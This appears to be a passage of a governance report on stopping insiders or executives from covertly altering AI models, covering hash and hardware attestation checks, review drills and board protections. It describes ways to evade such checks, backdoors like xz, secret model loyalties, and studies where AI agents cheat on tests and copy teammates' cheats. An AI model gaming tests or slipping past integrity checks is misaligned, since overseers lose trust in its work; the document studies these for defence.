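After approvers sign a checkpoint, someone could still put a different model into service. Banerjee and Aarne would require several approvals for each release and an independent check that the model in service is the approved one. The company would log who approved the model, what tests staff ran and how the model should behave. It would then regularly check the running model against the approved hash.

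Kliukovkin examined this gap in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. In the usual setup, each server downloads the model from a storage address when it starts. The address stays the same if someone replaces the file, so the server will load whatever file is there. Kliukovkin proposed that KServe require the expected hash and not start the server if the file doesn't match.

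In his measurements, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. A company that hashes during the download therefore has little reason to object that the check is slow.

Kliukovkin acknowledges two weaknesses. Anyone who can rewrite the file that states the expected hash can approve their own model, so that file needs the same protection and quorum as the system prompt. The check also happens only once, at start-up, so someone with access to the server could alter the weights afterwards. If only the main program then restarts, it will load the altered weights without another check.

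Prompts need the same comparison, but just before the text reaches the model. The approved file may be only part of what the model reads, as the antisemitic Grok replies of July 2025 showed. The serving software can hash each fixed part of the assembled text, such as the main prompt and the tool descriptions, and raise an alarm if any hash isn't on the approved list. It can skip hashing the user's messages.

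### When the running file is not the approved one

The model in service often has a different hash from the original file simply because the company has quantised it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If approvers signed the original file, their signatures don't show whether the quantised file is a faithful copy.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured the problem among public models that people run on their own computers. They examined the 200 most-downloaded collections in a popular compressed format, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression under the same conditions and compare the results. They point out that signing the compressed file doesn't solve this, because someone who tampered with it could sign it just as easily.

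In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight compressed files exactly after working out the missing details, which were a setting in the build software and, for some models, the precise recipe for each part of the network. A different choice of setting had changed how computers rounded numbers, which changed the contents of the file. One choice produced identical files on all the machines they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

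An AI company can apply this easily because it controls its own machines. It should fix the setting, record the recipe, and have a second team compress the approved weights independently. If the hashes differ, somebody has made a mistake or tampered with the file. Without a fixed setting, the second team would have to accept small differences, and Liu and Tsai found that random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as such differences. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully aimed change at all.

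An honest second team can reproduce a model file exactly and still miss one attack. Researchers have built weights that behave well at full size but badly after compression. Approvers should therefore run their tests on the compressed model that users will receive, and sign its hash too.

### Evidence from the hardware

So far, each check depends on software that the company's administrators could replace with a version that always reports a match. Hardware attestation moves the check into a chip. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, where the server's operators can't read it. As the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, then signs the list of hashes. Someone elsewhere can compare the signed list with the approved one without trusting the operators.

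Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple records the hashes of the servers' software in a public log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server's attested software appears in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. If an Apple engineer installed unlisted software on a server, phones would stop sending it requests.

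Apple designed the system to protect users' privacy, but the same arrangement would help protect a model's integrity if the attested list included the weights and the fixed prompts. Importantly, the customer's device makes the comparison. Apple still makes the chips and writes the phone software that checks them, so its leaders could in principle weaken both. But they would have to do so in products that outside researchers examine, which is much harder to hide than a change on a private server.

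Most AI companies rely on chips from other manufacturers, and these don't yet offer everything such a system needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which many AI companies use, depend on a separate processor in the host computer, and that commercial suppliers don't claim their protections withstand physical attacks on the chip. Because new security features take years to develop, the paper advises AI companies to start negotiating with suppliers early.

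| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash at start-up | A swapped or damaged file | A change after loading, or a false entry in the approved list |
| Independent compression | Tampering during compression | Harm already present in the approved weights |
| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software or files, even if administrators lie | Physical attacks, and machines that nobody asks to attest |
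| Test questions sent as an ordinary user | Changed behaviour in the live product | Rare triggers and versions for special customers |

### Why training is harder to verify

A deployed model keeps the same hash until the next release, but a training run has no fixed hash, and repeating it rarely produces exactly the same weights.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. Training divides enormous sums among thousands of chips, and the order in which partial results arrive can vary. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow.

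Engineers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on runs that auditors can repeat exactly. Until auditors can do this, they have to decide how large a difference to accept as innocent, and an attacker can try to stay below that limit.

A company that saves checkpoints can at least put each one's hash in the log as soon as it exists, so that nobody can substitute a different history later. Rerunning random stretches of training between checkpoints can still miss tampering. If someone altered one stretch out of 100 and the auditors rerun five, they have a 5% chance of rerunning the altered one. The auditors should pick the stretches after training ends, so that nobody knows in advance which ones are safe to alter.

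### What security standards require

Several published security standards call for two or more approvers, but mainly to prevent theft. The best known is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights, and explicitly excludes model integrity.

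Multi-party authorisation appears at level 3, the first level designed to withstand insiders. At least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, such as the software that controls access to the weights. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement, whether through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. This rule trusts executives to help protect the weights, though level 4 also calls for vetting investors and other people in positions of influence.

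A company could meet these requirements and still let one person rewrite a system prompt, because the prompt isn't part of the weights. One of RAND's measures would transfer easily to system prompts. At level 3, staff keep a read-only reference copy of all software that protects the weights and frequently compare the running software with it. RAND notes that a company could extend this comparison to check the integrity of the whole system.

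RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains how to guard against another kind of theft, that of the research ideas behind a model. Its main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole. That is sensible against spies, but a company that adopts it should make sure that approvers still have access to everything they need to judge a change.

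The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's highest security level and includes integrity among its aims. It comes from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft requires two people to authorise sensitive actions, especially those involving the most capable models or the keys that protect them, and recommends enforcing this with divided keys or approval software. It also calls for chips to continually send attestations to a tamper-evident log.

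However, each company decides which actions are sensitive, so it could comply without requiring a second approver for prompts. The company's own chief security officer or a site manager certifies its buildings, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The concern is greater if the rules are meant to constrain the chief executive, who can usually replace a security officer.

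Company commitments have followed RAND's emphasis on protecting model weights from theft. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it included two-party authorisation for access to model weights and said the new measures were meant to make the weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise recommends security levels, based on RAND's, to keep weights from leaving the company. xAI's framework of June 2026 names no approvers for prompt changes. Anyone assessing a company should therefore ask how many people must approve copying its weights and, separately, how many must approve changing its model's behaviour.

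### What a complete log leaves out

An approved change may be bad even if every signature is valid and every running file matches its approved hash. If seven people approve a prompt that misleads users, the log will show seven valid signatures. The log can still help people judge the decision later by letting them compare the intended effect that the approvers signed with what the model did.

A signature also doesn't prove that the approver understood the change. Larkfield could record how long each approver had the files open and which tests they ran, but a careless approver can leave files open without reading them. The log can still reveal obvious neglect, such as approving 60,000 training examples in two minutes.

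The most serious omission is a system that was never logged. A Merkle tree can prove that it contains an entry, but no calculation can rule out another model elsewhere in the company. An executive could have a loyal engineer run a second version on separate machines, for the executive's own use or for a favoured customer, while the official model passes every check.

Investigators would have to look for such a system by other means. They could compare the machines that attest to the log with purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use, and ask about any machines that don't attest. This should work well for detecting someone secretly training a large model from scratch, which takes thousands of chips, but much less well for detecting someone fine-tuning an existing model, which may take only a few servers. Fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights, however, so the limits on copying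 that RAND designed to stop thieves also make an unlogged version harder to create.

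## Testing whether reviewers catch harmful changes

Valid signatures don't show whether approvers would notice a harmful change. The closest evidence comes from code review, which researchers have studied for decades.

### What code review catches and misses

Reviewers miss many defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite research in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found made code harder to maintain but did not stop it working. Someone approving a system prompt could likewise focus on clumsy wording and fail to consider whom a sentence helps.

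Reviewers are much more likely to find a problem when they are looking for that kind of problem. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users of a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with a method that experts had long known to be weak. Of the 33 people given no special instructions, one found the first flaw (3%) and seven found the second (21%). Of those told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it covered only items relevant to that code.

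Some reviewers who missed the flaws said they had been thinking about the code's structure, and one had assumed that someone else would assess security separately. An AI company should therefore ask its approvers a specific question about every change, such as "Whom would this change favour?" This takes almost no effort, but it only partly solves the problem, since more than half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems still missed the leaked passwords. Experience doesn't guarantee success either. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), reviewers examined software with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven.

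Reviewers pay less attention to each file when a change is large. Rahman, Codabux and Roy analysed 330,343 proposed changes from 182 software projects and found that each additional file in a change cut the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. They also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file listed than in the last. Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023).

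A company could set similar limits on prompt edits, and show each approver the files in a different order so that they don't all tire at the same file. But small changes are not always safe. In Rahman and colleagues' data, changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and very small and very large changes had higher rates. Reviewers may have too little context to judge very small changes.

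Hardly any of this research concerns deliberate harm. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), the best-known study of missed security flaws, identified 239 security defects that had escaped review in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change needs a review. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises the earlier study as finding that the failed reviews tended to be shorter and to cover more directories. These defects were overwhelmingly honest mistakes, and nobody had placed them where reviewers were least likely to look. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that security practitioners who met in September 2024 knew of no reliable automatic way to detect malicious changes and relied on human review instead. The detection rates above therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch an insider who is trying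 to hide a harmful change.

### How a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in xz Utils

The best-documented attempt of that kind involved xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs it from emails and code. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, other people, probably invented, emailed to complain that Collin was slow and to demand another maintainer. One asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" By the end of that year, Jia Tan could commit changes to xz directly.

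In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's servers. The code was in files that looked like damaged test data, which people don't expect to be able to read. The script that activated the backdoor appeared only in the packaged release, so a reviewer who read the whole main repository would not have seen that script.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted only eight malicious changes in Jia Tan's 2.6 years of work. Jia Tan also fixed documentation, answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code, some of it quite complicated, and did it reasonably well. Przymus and Durieux conclude that such behaviour is very hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic volunteer.

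The attack is an imperfect test of multi-party review because Jia Tan could change the project alone. A second approver could have asked why a compression program needed new unreadable files. But a second approver can also miss harmful changes. That same month, Jia Tan disabled a security feature by inserting a small typo into a test for it. The project's records name Collin as the person who accepted that change, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo.

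Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he explained that he had noticed remote logins using too much processing power and failed logins taking 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux systems had adopted the new version.

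Freund succeeded by measuring what the software did, and a company can do the same on purpose. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs a program before and after a change and flags new behaviour outside what the program normally does. Larkfield similarly compares answers under the old and new prompts, and could also compare speed. A company has to run such tests itself because outsiders can't take a chatbot apart the way Freund could take apart the suspect program on his own computer. A customer who notices that a chatbot has become slower has no way to find out why.

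At an AI company, the equivalent of Jia Tan would be an engineer with three years of useful work and careful reviews. His record is a good reason to make him an approver, but his own changes still need review. Complaints that review is slow may be fair, as DORA's research suggests, but the company should respond by training more approvers without waiving the procedure for adding them.

### AI systems as authors and reviewers

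Jia Tan spent years building a reputation by hand, with some help from translation software and grammar checkers. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this much easier. They suggest crediting automated work to the tool that did it, so that people don't earn trust for work a program did.

AI also produces more changes for people to review. Suppose an approver spends four hours a day on 24 changes, or ten minutes on each. If AI agents raise the number to 240, she has one minute for each and will be tempted to let another AI system read them for her.

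An AI reviewer can be very good at finding a fault it knows to look for. In one experiment described below, a model approved only 1 of 172 pieces of code that cheated on a test. But two studies from November 2026 found that teams of AI agents can go wrong even when the agents check one another's work.

The first paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams running on the same model. It followed up *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that such teams met business goals better but behaved less ethically. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to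 $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote one part. The programs written by teams caught fewer sepsis cases than those written by single agents:

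| Model | Fall in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 |

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to check the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.

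Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

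The airmen at Minot made a similar mistake when each crew relied on checks that another had skipped. A company could apply the same remedy to a quorum of reviewers by naming one approver for each change who must judge the effect of the complete system, and who can request any test and stop the release. The other reviewers would still examine the parts they know best.

The second study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they could read a record of their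 teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who later saw those cheats in the record learned from them and cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats were marked "rejected". Warnings from an honest agent in the team's chat worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, and 82% did if it was marked "accepted".

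These results depend on the model and the task. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every problem had the same kind of faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the tendency to cheat on a new problem disappeared.

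Even so, they create a difficulty for the signed log. It has to keep every refused change so that people can investigate it later, but AI agents that draft changes should not be able to read those refusals. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. Until someone runs that test, hiding the refusals is an easy precaution.

AI reviewers also can't supply independent approvals. Five copies of one model have the same weights, so a kind of harm that one consistently misses will probably get past all five. If someone has given the model a secret loyalty, all five copies have it. A model from another company is a better second reader, though it may have learned from much of the same text. The software should let an AI reviewer stop a change or move it to a higher tier, but should never count its approval towards the quorum.

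### Warning signs in the log

A company can look for signs of failing review in records it already keeps. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions, not proof of neglect.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Compare the time taken with the length of the change; 1,000 words take about four minutes to read | The approver had already studied a draft |
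| No refusals | Count refusals and requests for corrections | Authors fix weak proposals before submitting them |
| The same two people always approve each other's changes | Compare the pairs with those the rota should have produced | Only two people understand the subject |
| Frequent emergency changes | Count them by author and reason, and see how many a full quorum later ratified | A new product keeps failing |

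If one proposed change in ten should be refused, the chance that 50 in a row are all acceptable is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A company that has approved 50 in a row either has unusually careful authors or has reviewers who aren't refusing changes they should.

Someone who doesn't approve changes should check these figures every month and report them to both management and the outside approvers. Good figures don't show that review works, because approvers can learn to wait four minutes before they click, and some will occasionally refuse a harmless change to look diligent. Comments don't show it either. In Rahman and colleagues' data, files that received more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later.

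### Drills with planted changes

To find out whether approvers would catch a harmful change, a company has to test them with one. In an authorised drill, organisers submit a harmful change through the normal process without warning the approvers, and software prevents it from reaching users. The organisers should not work with the approvers, and at least one organiser should come from outside the company.

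1. The organisers write the harmful change and a harmless version of it, and submit them at different times.
2. Before submitting either, they deposit a description of the drill with the outside approvers and put its hash in the log. Otherwise, someone caught making a real attack could claim it was a drill.
3. They add the harmful text to a list that the publishing software will always block, however many people approve it. Only the organisers can read the list.
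4. Once the approvers have decided, the organisers tell them about the drill, record the result and keep the harmful text away from AI agents that might copy it.

Drills pair each harmful change with a harmless one because an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) uses such pairs to test software reviewers, and specifies the flaw they have to identify in each malicious change. Drills should likewise count a refusal as a catch only if the approver names the planted problem. For Larkfield, the harmful change might be the instruction to "prefer first-hand statements about technology founders", and the harmless one an instruction to check quotations against the original documents.

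Drills must come without warning because the Braz experiment showed that people do much better when they know what to look for. Approvers who know that any change might be a drill may also stay more alert in general, though the experiment did not test this.

A few successes prove less than managers may think. Suppose the approvers have a true miss rate of p, meaning that a harmful change has a chance p of passing the whole quorum. As with random samples of training data, the chance of n drills without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence:

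p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drills, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a team that caught all 20 could still be missing about one harmful change in seven. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Number of drills | Highest plausible miss rate if the team missed none | If it missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Sixty drills a year is about five a month, and the harmless versions double the number of extra reviews to 120. A company that reviews a few thousand changes a year can handle that. It could not easily run 300 drills, so it will probably never be able to show that its miss rate is below 1%.

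The figures also hold only if the drills are alike. If Larkfield divides 60 drills equally among slanted instructions, coded text, doctored training data and misuse of the emergency procedure, it has only 15 of each. Even if approvers catch all 15 of one kind, their miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 18%, and an attacker will choose whichever kind they handle worst. The company should publish the results for each kind separately within its review system and run more drills of the kinds that approvers have missed.

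A drill tests whether reviewers catch only the kinds of harm that its organisers thought of. Organisers should therefore base some drills on real cases, such as the xz test files or the sentence that protected Musk and Trump from criticism. They should use each drill only once, because approvers talk to one another.

### Requests that seem to come from the top

Most drills test whether approvers can recognise harm. If the request seems to come from a senior leader, the drill also tests whether they are willing to refuse, and someone who is excellent at recognising harm may be poor at refusing.

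Combining the results can hide this. Suppose Larkfield runs 54 drills in which the request comes from an ordinary colleague and six in which it seems to come from Tom Ferris. The approvers miss one of the 54 and three of the six. Their overall miss rate is 4 in 60, or about 7%, which looks tolerable, but they missed half of the requests that seemed to come from Ferris. Larkfield should report the Ferris drills separately and run at least 20 of them, since even if the approvers caught all six, their true miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

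The drills should copy the ways a leader might apply pressure. A message in Ferris's name could ask an approver to sign before tonight's launch and read the text later. An assistant could phone the person on call at 3 a.m. and say the chief executive has declared an emergency. A manager could ask to move a change down a tier because "Tom has already agreed to it". In each case, the right response is to follow the normal procedure and log the request and the name of the person who made it.

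Ferris must consent in advance to the use of his name, but he should not know when the drills will happen or what they will contain. The outside approvers should control the schedule, because a chief executive who controlled it could cancel awkward drills or find out which approvers give in most easily. For the same reason, he should see the combined results but not who refused him.

These drills also give approvers a safe excuse to refuse a real improper order, because they can treat it as a possible drill. But refusing a message that may be a test takes less courage than refusing a chief executive who is standing at your desk and decides whether you get promoted, so the true miss rate under pressure is probably higher than the drills suggest.

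## Preventing executives from overriding the review

Outside a drill, Tom Ferris can dismiss an approver who refuses him. He can also rewrite the policy behind the review software and give orders to the engineers who run it. Banerjee and Aarne expect executives to face the most temptation or pressure to subvert a model when a sudden advance makes their systems far more capable.

No internal rule can make an override impossible, but a company can ensure that an executive needs several people's help to override the review, and that someone the executive can't dismiss finds out in time to object.

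| Constraint | How an executive could defeat it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Executives have no administrator rights | Order an administrator to act, or appoint a more willing one | Require two administrators for every change to the controls |
| Changing the review rules takes the same quorum as a fundamental change to the model | Replace the approvers first | Apply the same quorum to the list of approvers |
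| The board hears when an approver leaves or a control goes off | Fill the board with allies, or sideline an approver without removing her | Have software send the notice, and send it to the outside approvers too |
| All staff can read the log | Close it in the name of secrecy | Treat closing it as switching off a control |
| Staff can report an improper order safely | Have the reports sent to him, or dismiss the person for breaching confidentiality | Send reports to an outside director, and agree in advance what staff may disclose |

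Larkfield can safely remove Ferris's administrator account, because he doesn't need one to run the company. It is harder to block the other ways he could regain access. Many systems have a recovery account in case every administrator is locked out, and whoever holds its password can switch off the review. Larkfield could split that password between an engineer and an outside approver. If switching off the review also requires two administrators, one who gets a late call from Ferris can truthfully say she can't do it alone, which is easier than refusing a chief executive.

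The quorum for rule changes keeps Ferris from reducing the required approvals to one and then publishing his preferred prompt. Larkfield should also apply new rules only to proposals submitted after they take effect. Otherwise, Ferris could get a rejected change approved by loosening the rule it failed to meet.

Ferris would have a plausible excuse for closing the log, since some entries contain secrets and security experts advise companies to limit what each employee knows. Larkfield can hide the text of a sensitive entry but leave its date, tier, author and approvers visible. Any employee could then notice and question a change to the safety instructions made at 3 a.m. with two approvals instead of three.

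Reporting a bad change is risky because the evidence is nearly always confidential. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promises about outside assessment.

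These accounts don't establish that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns. But an employee who wants to report a secret order needs to know beforehand that she is allowed to send the evidence to someone. Larkfield could state in its employment contracts that sending any log entry to an outside approver or a named director never breaches confidentiality.

### Protecting the approvers

Under the four-tier scheme, a fundamental change needs approval from three of four employees and two of three outsiders. Ferris could replace all four employees in an afternoon, so the outsiders need the most protection.

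Suppose the outsiders serve three-year terms, with one term ending each year, and Ferris can't dismiss anyone early. Even if he chose every replacement, he would need two friendly outsiders, and the vacancies would come 12 months apart. If the board or the remaining outsiders chose the replacements, waiting wouldn't help him.

The US government has long used this method. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, points to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank pays its own costs from interest on government securities. Caputo suggests similar protection for safety teams inside AI companies. The board would ratify their appointments instead of just being consulted, and a separate fund would pay them so that their jobs didn't depend on the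 company's growth.

He was responding to a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities, but the leadership appointed its chair and members, who had no protection against removal. The board relied on this group to tell it about risks, so it depended on people chosen by the chief executive it was supposed to oversee.

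Removal "for cause" needs a definition, or a refusal could become the cause. Larkfield could list the grounds, such as taking a bribe or repeatedly missing reviews, and let the board decide whether one applies. Employees are harder to protect because an approver also has an ordinary job, which Ferris can abolish. Larkfield could at least make her dismissal useless to him:

- If an approver leaves involuntarily while a proposal awaits her decision, the proposal lapses.
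- Her replacement can't vote on fundamental changes for 90 days.
- If the company dismisses her within a year of a refusal, the separate fund pays her a year's salary, unless the board finds cause.

Ferris might leave the approver in the role but give her a worse manager, a smaller bonus or too much other work. The software should therefore also notify the board when an approver's pay, manager or duties change.

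### Who stands above the executive

A notice to the board is useful only if the directors are able and willing to act. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make his removal last. Dismissal is also too drastic a response to one bad instruction. Directors may find it easier to refuse a single change, because that doesn't put the whole company at risk.

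Anthropic divides power between a trust and its co-founders, according to Fortune's article on its filing to go public, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

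For a review rule, the trust's power matters more, because the board oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is one of the founders. A notice sent to the board would reach directors whom the founders' share didn't elect. According to Fortune, the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The trust would be a much weaker check if the founders' share were enough to pass an amendment, so anyone assessing Anthropic should find out whose votes are needed.

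Electing directors doesn't let the trustees see when a prompt is changed or an approver is dismissed, so notices should go to them as well as to the board. The founders could stay in control for a long time. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do this without losing the vote. Their control ends only once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

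Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who doubted that structures such as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board would restrain the profit motive. Tallarita thought no internal safety team would survive unless the company's basic structure included a power that could counterbalance the chief executive.

At Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, no one has such power over the founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He held about 61% of the votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can choose and replace the directors who would receive a notice.

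A founder can still give away one specific power. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into a trust to pay for an Oversight Board of outsiders. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company unless carrying them out would break the law, but its advice on general policy doesn't. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. The board could still rule on individual posts, but Meta had changed the policy it had to apply. Outsiders at Larkfield would be in the same position if they could refuse a prompt but not an edit to the model specification.

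### What outside assessors can see and publish

If nobody inside a company can restrain its leader, outsiders may at least be able to watch. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes do inside banks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment and internal tools.

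The publication terms are better than before. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, though it can require some redactions. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company could have vetoed their whole review or redacted any of it, although it did neither. They also based the review solely on Anthropic's own internal report.

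A company can still redact much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence showed. If assessors reviewed changes to a model, their contract should forbid the company from redacting the name of an executive who ordered a change, because the name wouldn't help a competitor.

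OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). It involves METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity. Transluce sets out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

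| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
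| What the assessor can say about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether they affected important findings | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions |
| Records of changes | Possibly, if ordinary staff can read them | None named | "Training intervention records" |

Apollo's training intervention records are the closest thing to a change log in these terms. They presumably show when staff altered a training run, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they include the names of the people who asked for or approved the change. OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, but not system prompts or approval records. An assessor who wants those should have them written into the contract.

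The assessors are also mostly looking for a different problem. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model trained to serve OpenAI's chief executive might pass, because it would be doing what at least one developer intended.

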